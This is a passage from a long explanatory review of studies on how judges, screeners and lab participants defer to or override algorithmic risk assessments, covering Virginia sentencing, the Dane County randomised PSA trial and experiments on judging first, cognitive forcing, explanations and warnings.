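Deference can also make decisions harsher. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a tool to help decide whether to detain people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* (Hausman, 2024) found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations were now much more common. Supervisors, whose review is supposed to catch what officers miss, partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release, which brought those decisions back into line with the tool. According to Albright, release rates fell by half, but ICE changed the tool's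 risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for all of the fall.

### When an override is not a mistake

The bail studies evaluate a decision by whether the person later missed court or was arrested. But a judge may have a legitimate aim that the tool ignores. If so, her override can make the predictions worse without being a mistake. This is the main objection to treating overrides as errors, and the best evidence for it comes from sentencing in Virginia.

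Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to risk tools but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The tools did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. A longer draft, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that the state's tool for drug and property offenders did influence judges, since people just below the cut-off for an alternative sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it.

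Among defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from prison than older defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a defendant's risk score and counts in favor of prison. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive, less to blame and likely to grow out of crime.

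Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points after Virginia adopted the tool, so the judges' discretion prevented most of the harm to young people. In the published version of the paper, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A legislature might reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff, and it can't decide which to do by measuring the tool's predictive accuracy.

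The judges do not seem to have been correcting the tool's predictions. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score from court records and found that it did not help explain when judges departed from the official score. Women and unemployed people, like young people, were more likely to receive an alternative to jail. Mercy explains this better than an ability to predict reoffending more accurately than the tool.

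Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such estimates may be too high, because judges might also dislike jailing teenagers, and Kleinberg and colleagues may have mistaken some of that reluctance for bad prediction.

The objection has less force against Angelova and colleagues. The judges they studied had only one lawful aim, so a judge who pursued another was failing at her legal task, even if her motives were good. The researchers also repeated their analysis separately for defendants aged 25 or younger and for older ones. Within the younger group, leniency toward the young could not make a judge look worse, yet an estimated 84% of judges still did worse than the tool, compared with 90% in the older group.

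In Virginia, the judicial discretion that protected young people also left room for racial disparities. When the tool did not recommend an alternative to jail, judges were about three percentage points less likely to grant one to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. The data may omit some relevant difference between the cases, but it is hard to name a legitimate sentencing aim that would produce this gap. Among the judges who appeared to respond most to the tool, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew after the tool was introduced.

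A judge can also use a surrogate check for a good reason. If she spared everyone under 23 without reading further, her aim would be respectable, but she would still have ignored the rest of the file. Virginia's judges do not appear to have done this. Being under 23 raised a defendant's chance of an alternative by only 6 or 7 percentage points, so other facts usually decided the matter. By contrast, the federal probation officers moved 93% of people with a sex offence to the same level.

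Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders adds to the evidence about blame. It could only recommend longer sentences, and only for people with higher scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after courts began using it. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some political protection if they wanted to be lenient. A judge could point out that the tool had not recommended a longer sentence.

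The tool for drug and property offenders lost influence over time. The jump at its cut-off was largest in the first two years and in most later years was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative to jail also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most studies treat a judge's tendency to follow a tool as fixed. Virginia's experience suggests that it can change, so a study of a tool's first year may be a poor guide to how people will review its recommendations five years later.

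### A fault in the scores

In the court studies, researchers had to infer the tool's mistakes from how people later behaved. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made some mistakes much easier to identify. Screeners at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the tool's inputs and displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

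The screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty, so they must have been responding to something in the case other than the score.

The screeners had two good sources of information that the fault did not affect. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. A screener who read about several earlier investigations and then saw a very low score had a reason to doubt the score. Hall's judge would be in the same position if she had the hospital letter. With only his scores and the charge, she could not discover that one of the entries was misleading, however carefully she thought.

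The fault is an imperfect measure of how many errors the screeners caught. They also departed from many correct scores, and they may have departed from wrong ones for reasons unrelated to the mistakes. Large errors are easier to notice than small ones, so the result also depends on which errors the software made. Still, these were experienced staff making real decisions without knowing that anyone would test them, and they did not simply accept the displayed scores.

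## The randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers ran a deliberate experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, whereas the one in Allegheny County resulted from a software fault. The Dane County court gave judges the PSA in only about half of their bail cases, chosen effectively at random. An analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, compares the decisions judges made with the PSA's recommendation, the decisions they made without it, and the tool's recommendations alone.

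### How the trial worked

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, describes the procedure. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. If it was odd, the judge got no printout. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

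In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. In either group, Hall's lawyer could therefore have mentioned his hospital stay, but only a judge with the printout would have seen the scores that the stay distorted.

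The judge chose between a signature bond, which released the person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which required the person to deposit money before going home. The county's rule combined the PSA scores with other information, such as the type of charge, to recommend one or the other. The analyses cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first hearing in the study.

### Baseline agreement

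| Recommended | Ordered | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The top two rows are the cases in which the order matched the recommendation. They add up to 69.9% when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when she had. The 69.9% is the baseline agreement. It cannot include any deference, because nobody can defer to a recommendation she has not seen. Subtracting it from the agreement rate leaves the net effect of showing the recommendation:

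75.5% − 69.9% = 5.6 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points for this difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5 points. The estimated difference implies that about 93% of the agreement would have occurred without the printout.

Because signature bonds are common, the judges and the tool would often agree by chance. Without the printout, judges ordered bail for 25.2% of people, and the tool recommended it for 36.5%. If the judges had picked their 25.2% at random, they would still have matched the tool in 57% of cases (0.252 × 0.365 + 0.748 × 0.635). The baseline of 69.9% therefore shows only limited agreement beyond chance.

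The printout moved decisions in both directions. When the tool recommended bail, judges ordered it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, judges ordered one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of people given bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. A court that tracked only its bail rate would have concluded that the PSA had no influence.

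Some of the 5.6 points may not be deference, because the printout also contained facts. A judge who learned from it about an old warrant might have changed her mind on the merits. The recommendation in Kentucky, which gave judges no new facts, had an effect of similar size, though on a different measure and only for people near a cut-off. The Dane County figure is also a net effect. If the printout moved some decisions away from the recommendation, it must have moved more than 5.6% of decisions towards it.

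A judge who sees the PSA in half her cases may learn how it works and apply that knowledge in the other half. Her decisions in the two halves would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that the printout in one case affected decisions in others and found support for their assumption that it did not, but slow learning over many months would be hard to detect.

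### Comparing mistakes that nobody can see

Measuring accuracy rather than agreement raises the selective labels problem again. Researchers can count the false negatives, people who were given a signature bond and then rearrested, but not the false positives, people given cash bail who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by estimating only the difference in false positives between the two groups. Everyone who would stay free of arrest on a signature bond either gets one (a correct release) or gets cash bail (an unnecessary one). So in each group,

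share who would stay free of arrest = correct releases + unnecessary bail.

Nobody knows the share on the left. But the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with how people behave, so the share is the same in both groups, apart from chance. That gives

correct releases (shown) + unnecessary bail (shown) = correct releases (hidden) + unnecessary bail (hidden),

and therefore

change in unnecessary bail = correct releases (hidden) − correct releases (shown).

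Everything on the right is observable. (One line of the PNAS article prints this difference with the sign reversed, but its main theorem has it the right way round.)

Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52 | 54 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 23 | 21 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 25 |
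| Unnecessary bail, if 70 of the 100 would stay free of arrest | 18 | 16 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 60 of the 100 would stay free of arrest | 8 | 6 |

Showing the recommendation reduces unnecessary bail orders by 2 per 100 people whether the unknown share is 70 or 60, although the total number of such orders depends heavily on that share. It also reduces missed rearrests by 2, so it prevents 4 mistakes per 100 people. We still can't tell whether the judges' mistakes fell from 41 to 37 or from 31 to 27.

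Researchers can use this method without knowing everything the judge knew, which is its main advantage over the one Imai and colleagues used for their more detailed estimates. But the method assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between signature bond and bail. Judges in Dane County could also order monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders. If the printout led them to attach more of these to signature bonds, some people might have behaved better for that reason, and researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to better choices about whom to release.

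### Whether the recommendation helped

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in missed rearrests, unnecessary bail or the total of the two, which they call the misclassification rate. Their article plots these estimates without printing the numbers, but Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which are enough for a simple version of the calculation. The table gives the change, in percentage points of all cases, when the judge saw the recommendation.

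| Outcome | Missed cases (false negatives) | Unnecessary bail (false positives) | All mistakes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 (−6.6 to +8.1) |
| New violent arrest | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 (−3.0 to +7.0) |

Mistakes fell slightly for one outcome and rose slightly for the other two, and every interval includes zero.

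The intervals are wide compared with the largest improvement anyone could have hoped for. If the printout only ever moved judges towards the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if every change had corrected a mistake about new arrests, the misclassification rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is less than the 7.3-point margin of error in the first row. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin, but probably not by much, since those characteristics predict arrests only moderately well. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but it can't show whether the few changed decisions were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

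The researchers also found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation made judges better at departing from it, for example by overriding a recommendation of bail to release someone who then stayed out of trouble.

The change in cash bail differed by the person's sex, an easy substitute that the PSA does not use. With the printout, the share of women given cash bail fell from 20.9% to 16.2%, while the share of men rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. Judges may have trusted reassuring scores more readily for women and worrying scores more readily for men. But the trial included only 400 women, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on this point only suggestive.

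These results are also interim, because the 2025 article still uses only about 40% of the cases the court randomised from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. On CRAN, an archive of statistical software, the researchers write that they use the data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The article does not state how many judges took part and often refers to "the judge" in the singular, so the results may reflect the habits of very few people in one county.

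### The tool on its own

No group in the trial let the tool decide alone, so the researchers had to infer how well it would have done from the cases where it and the judge disagreed. There were 284 such cases among people whose judge did not see the recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, and the court records show what happened next. In the other 89, the judge ordered bail when the tool recommended release, so we don't know what those people would have done on a signature bond.

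Suppose, to invent a figure, that police rearrested 65 of the 195. The tool would have imposed unnecessary bail on the other 130. It would also have avoided between 0 and 89 unnecessary bail orders, depending on how many of the 89 would have been rearrested without bail. Overall, it would have imposed between 41 and 130 more unnecessary bail orders than the judge. But it could have either reduced or increased missed rearrests. It would have avoided 65 and added between 0 and 89, so the total could have been anywhere from 65 lower to 24 higher.

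The real calculation used both groups and the defendants' characteristics to narrow these ranges, and it gave similar results. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail, with no significant difference in missed rearrests. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. For new violent arrests, their longer 2024 draft puts the figure at 0.35, so the judge was better even if the two mistakes count equally. No weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100, made the tool clearly better than the judge.

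In the mid-Atlantic study, by contrast, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than their tool, but that study compared each judge with a tool that released the same number of people. In Dane County the tool recommended bail for over a third of people, while the judges ordered it for a quarter. Much of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the county's strict rule for turning scores into recommendations, and a milder rule might have done better with the same scores.

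The trial also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. This matters because cash bail does not always lead to detention. Of the 481 people who received it, police arrested 110 for a new crime, presumably after most of them had paid and been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

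The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, an openly available language model, which received the same facts as the PSA and had to choose between bond and bail. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

The researchers then looked for the best way to combine judge and tool. For new arrests, the data supported showing the PSA only when both main scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set. Hall has no violence flag, so under this rule his judge would not see the PSA. Even this rule would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

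### Over-reliance and surrogate checks

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this trial alongside observational studies and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which linked the tools to small reductions in incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). More than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias. They call the Dane County trial reasonably powered, which is fair for a large effect but not for the small one that 5.6 points of extra agreement could produce.

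The review found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools or use them as mental shortcuts, and it suggests this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. The evidence mostly supports this finding. Judges in Dane County still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. (The review says they followed it 70% of the time, but that is the figure for judges who did not see it.) Virginia's judges paid less attention to their tool over the years. The review leaves out the Kentucky study, which found limited deference.

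None of this rules out surrogate checks. Imagine a Dane County judge who orders bail whenever the charge is serious and a signature bond whenever it is not, and who ignores everything else. Suppose a quarter of defendants face a serious charge, and the tool recommends bail for 63% of them and 28% of the rest. The gap is plausible, because the county's rule takes the type of charge into account. She would match the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it:

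0.25 × 0.63 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.70.

If she sometimes deferred to the printout, her agreement with it would rise to about 75%. She would then have matched the trial's agreement rates without listening to any lawyers.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges seemed to decide in roughly this way without a risk tool. In Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton's 2001 bail experiment, a simple rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. An older study found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A simple rule can predict a judge's decisions well even if the judge considered other factors, because the factors in a case tend to point the same way. But these findings fit with the evidence from New York that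 judges give too much weight to the current charge.

The Dane County records include the charges, so researchers could test whether the charge predicted the judges' orders less strongly when the judges had the printout. If it did, the recommendation may have drawn the judges' attention to other parts of the case. The researchers had no record of what the lawyers told the judge, so they could not find out whether hearing about a hospital stay like Hall's would have changed the judge's order.

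## Laboratory experiments on the review task

The Dane County researchers could vary only whether the judge saw the printout. In a laboratory, researchers can give hundreds of people the same case and change one feature of the review at a time, such as when the recommendation appears. They also know what happened in every case, so the selective labels problem does not arise. But most participants are members of the public who do the task online for a few dollars. According to *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021), the results may not carry over to real decisions, because these people are not representative of experts and usually make predictions rather than decisions.

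### Predicting with a risk score

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 US felony defendants released before trial. The tool used five facts: age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings. Its AUC of 0.67 is typical of real pretrial tools. The researchers recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The profiles gave the same five facts plus race and sex. About half the participants also saw the tool's estimate.

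Participants earned more for better predictions, according to this formula:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. For example, a prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not.

| | Average score | False-positive rate (threshold of 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
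| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying its estimates. Only 24% of those who saw the estimates outscored the tool.

Green and Chen also measured how far the tool shifted people's estimates towards its own. Suppose people without the tool estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, the tool estimates 60%, and people who see the tool estimate 52%. The tool has shifted the estimate by 12 of the 20 points, so its influence is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, which means participants gave the tool slightly more weight than their own judgment.

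The tool's influence on participants depended on the defendant's race. When the tool's estimate was higher than their own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, the influence was about 0.6 for both. Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. This second gap seems to come more from double-counting than from race itself. Participants tended to go higher when the charge was violent or the record was long, although the tool had already counted both. Black defendants had longer records on average. The federal probation officers also double-counted, even though they had far more information and had to explain themselves.

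The more confident the participants were, the worse they performed. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no detectable relationship to its actual accuracy in the cases they saw.

The tool's influence looks much weaker in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). The researchers asked 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 of them towards the program's prediction.

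Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% before the advice to 77.3% after it. This rise of 5.6 percentage points is the same as in Dane County, but the tasks were so different that the match is a coincidence. In both places, most of the agreement existed without the advice.

People were not very good at telling when the program was right and they were wrong. Accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. Every answer was yes or no, so each change either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and the gain implies about 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes.

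The results of the two experiments differ partly because participants answered in different formats. Moving from 30% to 40% on a scale shows a response to the tool, but the same shift would not change a yes-or-no answer. Participants in the second experiment had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A claim that people rely too much or too little on a tool therefore means little without the details of the task.

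### From a prediction to a decision

A judge must estimate a risk and then decide what to do about it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how people make that decision. Their 2,140 participants considered either defendants awaiting trial or people applying for government loans to improve their homes. A quarter estimated risks, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. Within each group, only some saw a risk score.

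| | Defendants, no score | Defendants, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Score for predictions | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that fitted the outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

The risk score improved predictions in both settings, but it had little effect on decisions and made loan decisions slightly worse. People who saw the score thought loan applicants were much safer, yet did not refuse them less often. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk and less attentive to other aims, such as helping applicants on low incomes.

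Another explanation is that participants refused roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, regardless of how high the risks were. They would then have refused about as many people even after learning that everyone was safer. This is hard to rule out because the people who estimated the risks were not the ones who made the decisions. Under either explanation, better predictions did not lead to better loan decisions.

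With defendants, the score made decisions depend more on risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In Green and Chen's simulations, this shift reduced detention for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Here the risk score itself may be the surrogate. The participants' instructions described liberty and the harms of detention as well as risk, but the score quantified only risk. Someone who answers "How risky is he?" instead of "Should he go home?" has replaced the decision with a prediction. Participants did not seem to notice the substitution, since those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

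### Whether professionals do better

Real judges can also respond to a score differently depending on the defendant. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The judges may have used the score to support an impression they already had, as some of Esthappan's judges said they did.

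*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of professionals with the public. It uses a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. The researchers recruited 541 people online and 68 students and professionals in data science, criminology and related fields, including prison staff who used the real RisCanvi. Participants estimated how likely each of 11 former inmates was to return to prison within two years. Most then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

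The 68 specialists' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the tool. In the online group that used the most comparable display, it rose from 0.58 to 0.67. These figures are imprecise because each participant saw only 11 cases. If four of those 11 people had reoffended, there would be only 28 pairs to rank, and reversing one would change a participant's AUC by about 0.04. A later group of 14 professionals also started with a lower AUC than the 68 specialists, but the difference may be noise.

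Criminologists, psychologists and other experts in the field revised their estimates in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for the online participants and 13% for the data scientists. Expertise in prisons and expertise in statistics evidently affected people's use of the tool differently.

Portela and colleagues then held discussions with 13 of the specialists, which reveal more than the numbers about what people checked. Many said they had rushed through the first cases but slowed down when the tool's estimate was far from their own. Data scientists tended to choose a value between the two estimates. Experts in the field sometimes did the same, but kept their first estimate when they felt sure of it. The prison professionals also wanted to question the facts in the profile, and complained that "yes", "maybe" and "no" did not describe an inmate properly. A reviewer who questions the facts might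 find Hall's hospital letter, but the experiment gave participants no way to pursue the answers.

They also admitted that when filling in the real RisCanvi, they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the inmate deserves. Records of overrides would not show this. Cohen and colleagues warned that American probation officers might do the same if they were not allowed to override the tool. If this is common in Catalonia, some of the 95% agreement there reflects neither deference nor a careful check of the tool, because staff chose item values that would produce the score they wanted.

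### Judging before seeing the answer

Many offices show the reviewer a recommendation and ask her to confirm or change it. She could instead write down her own view before seeing the recommendation. Green and Chen compared writing a view first with several other arrangements in a second 2019 experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. 1,156 people assessed defendants and 732 assessed loans. Each participant made predictions about 40 people and was scored with the same formula as before.

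| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the tool's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging before seeing the estimate gave the best results of any version in both settings. The advantage over simply showing the estimate was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for loans.

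Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the tool's estimate for that case, scored 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for loans. These estimates already showed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the improvement over working without the tool, so most of the gain came from having seen the tool's answers in previous cases. Participants had apparently learned to predict more as the tool did, which is useful but different from examining each case more closely to find the tool's mistakes.

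The RisCanvi experiment points to a possible drawback. In its second round, people who knew they would see the tool's estimate made worse first estimates than people who never saw it (an AUC of 0.58 against 0.65 on one version of the display). Portela and colleagues suggest that they may have made less effort because they expected help. The comparison group had only 17 people and the evidence for a difference was weak, so the result is tentative. Still, reviewers could easily rush a first answer that they are free to change later.

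These results also make baseline agreement harder to measure. After a few dozen cases, a reviewer's first answer partly reflects what she has learned about the tool. An auditor who treats that answer as her independent view will overstate how often she would have agreed with the tool on her own.

Judging first may do more to limit racial bias than to raise accuracy. When the tool's estimate appeared with the case and was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. When people judged first, the gap was 0.07. Green and Chen calculated influence from each person's own first estimate in one version and from other people's average in the other, so the method may account for some of the drop. On a simpler measure without this problem, people who saw the tool's estimate straight away judged Black defendants more harshly relative to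 that estimate than white ones, by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among people who judged first.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) looked at cases where the machine was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the chance of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half judged it afterwards.

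In both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when it came before they made their own judgment. In the first experiment, even the people who saw the AI's rating early had already read the witness statements. The rating must therefore have led some of them to discount evidence they had read, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

Green and Chen's participants saw both good and bad estimates from the tool, and those who judged first were slightly more accurate overall. This counts against the concern that judging first only makes people stubborn, so that they reject good advice along with bad. For a reviewer like Hall's judge, though, judging first helps only if her first judgment rests on the right facts. If she looks at the word "assault" and writes "level 3" before she sees the recommendation, she has still made the surrogate check, only earlier.

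### Making people stop and think

Judging first is one of several techniques that psychologists call cognitive forcing. These techniques interrupt people at the moment of decision to push them to think analytically. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated effect of each.

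One forcing group made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestions. Another had to click a button to see them. A third had to wait 30 seconds, during which a message was displayed that the AI was processing the image. Two comparison groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. A final group had no AI.

People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the explanations straight away, but they still sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion when they would have chosen better alone. The versions that reduced this most were the least liked. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the technique may be less useful for the reviewers who need it most.

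People may have followed fewer wrong suggestions because they looked more closely at the meal, or because the interruption made them warier of the AI in general. The three techniques differ in how likely they are to make people look more closely. Choosing an ingredient requires looking at the photograph, whereas someone waiting 30 seconds can think about something else. A compulsory delay in court would give Hall's judge time to read the letter, but she would not learn from the delay that the letter mattered.

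The dislike matters outside the laboratory too, because a caseworker who sees an awkward screen fifty times a day has more reason to look for a shortcut than a paid participant who uses it for half an hour. She might type the same first answer each time, and the office would then have a record of independent judgments that nobody had made.

### Explanations

Buçinca and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found that explanations did not help reviewers see when an AI's reasoning was faulty. When the AI was wrong, people made worse final decisions than they would have made without it, even when it gave its reasons. The likely cause is that evaluating each explanation takes effort, so people instead form a general view of whether the system is competent. The mere presence of an explanation can make it seem so, and reviewers then check whether the AI gave a reason instead of whether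 the reason is good.

In one version of their second 2019 experiment, Green and Chen listed the facts that had notably raised or lowered the tool's estimate. They hoped this would prevent double-counting, since participants could see that the tool had already used the person's record. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the estimate alone.

The evidence is contradictory on whether explanations helped people tell good estimates from bad. When assessing loans, people who saw explanations relied on the tool more when its estimate was better, the only positive result among ten combinations of version and setting. When assessing defendants, people who saw the same kind of explanation relied on the tool less when its estimate was better. An office that adopted explanations because of the loan result could easily get the opposite effect.

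In Hall's case, an explanation of this kind would accurately list the missed hearing as a reason for his score. A curious judge might ask why he missed it, but a judge who only wanted to know whether the score had a sensible basis would be satisfied, because a missed hearing is one. The explanation covers how the tool used the entry, so it would not reveal the mistake, which is in what the entry leaves out.

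The explanations in these experiments were short lists of factors. A language model can write a fluent argument for its recommendation, which might be more persuasive, so the results may understate how much an explanation can persuade a reviewer.

### Outcomes, warnings and pay

Feedback about outcomes made participants' predictions worse in Green and Chen's experiment. Some participants learned after each prediction whether the person had reoffended or defaulted. They scored lowest among those with access to the tool, with 0.751 for defendants, which was no better than having no tool, and 0.779 for loans. Their predictions about defendants matched the tool's 43% of the time in the first case, but only 26% of the time on average after that. Many began to answer 0% or 100%, because they had seen that each person either reoffended or did not. An estimate of 40% can be exactly right for someone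 who then does not reoffend, but the feedback made it look like a mistake.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also told some participants the outcome after every case and found no effect on how often they followed the advice. Participants answered only yes or no, so their answers couldn't drift toward the ends of a scale. Each version had only 20 participants, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

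In both experiments, reviewers learned from the feedback what the defendant did later, but not what was wrong with the recommendation. Feedback that identified a missed document might work differently.

Warnings are easier to give than feedback. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever exactly 60% of the cells were dark. The table gives people's error rates on these images and on images with 40% dark cells, where the advice was correct. The last column comes from a later phase that tested whether people had adopted the AI's mistake.

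| | 60% dark (AI wrong) | 40% dark (AI right) | 60% dark, later phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |

The warning hardly changed how people reviewed the AI's advice. Those who received it still made eight times as many mistakes on the wrongly labelled images as people with no AI. The warning seems to have helped more afterwards, when fewer of the warned participants repeated the AI's error. Error rates also varied widely between people, which suggests some followed the wrong advice nearly every time and others hardly ever. A group's average catch rate can therefore look acceptable even if a few reviewers catch almost nothing.

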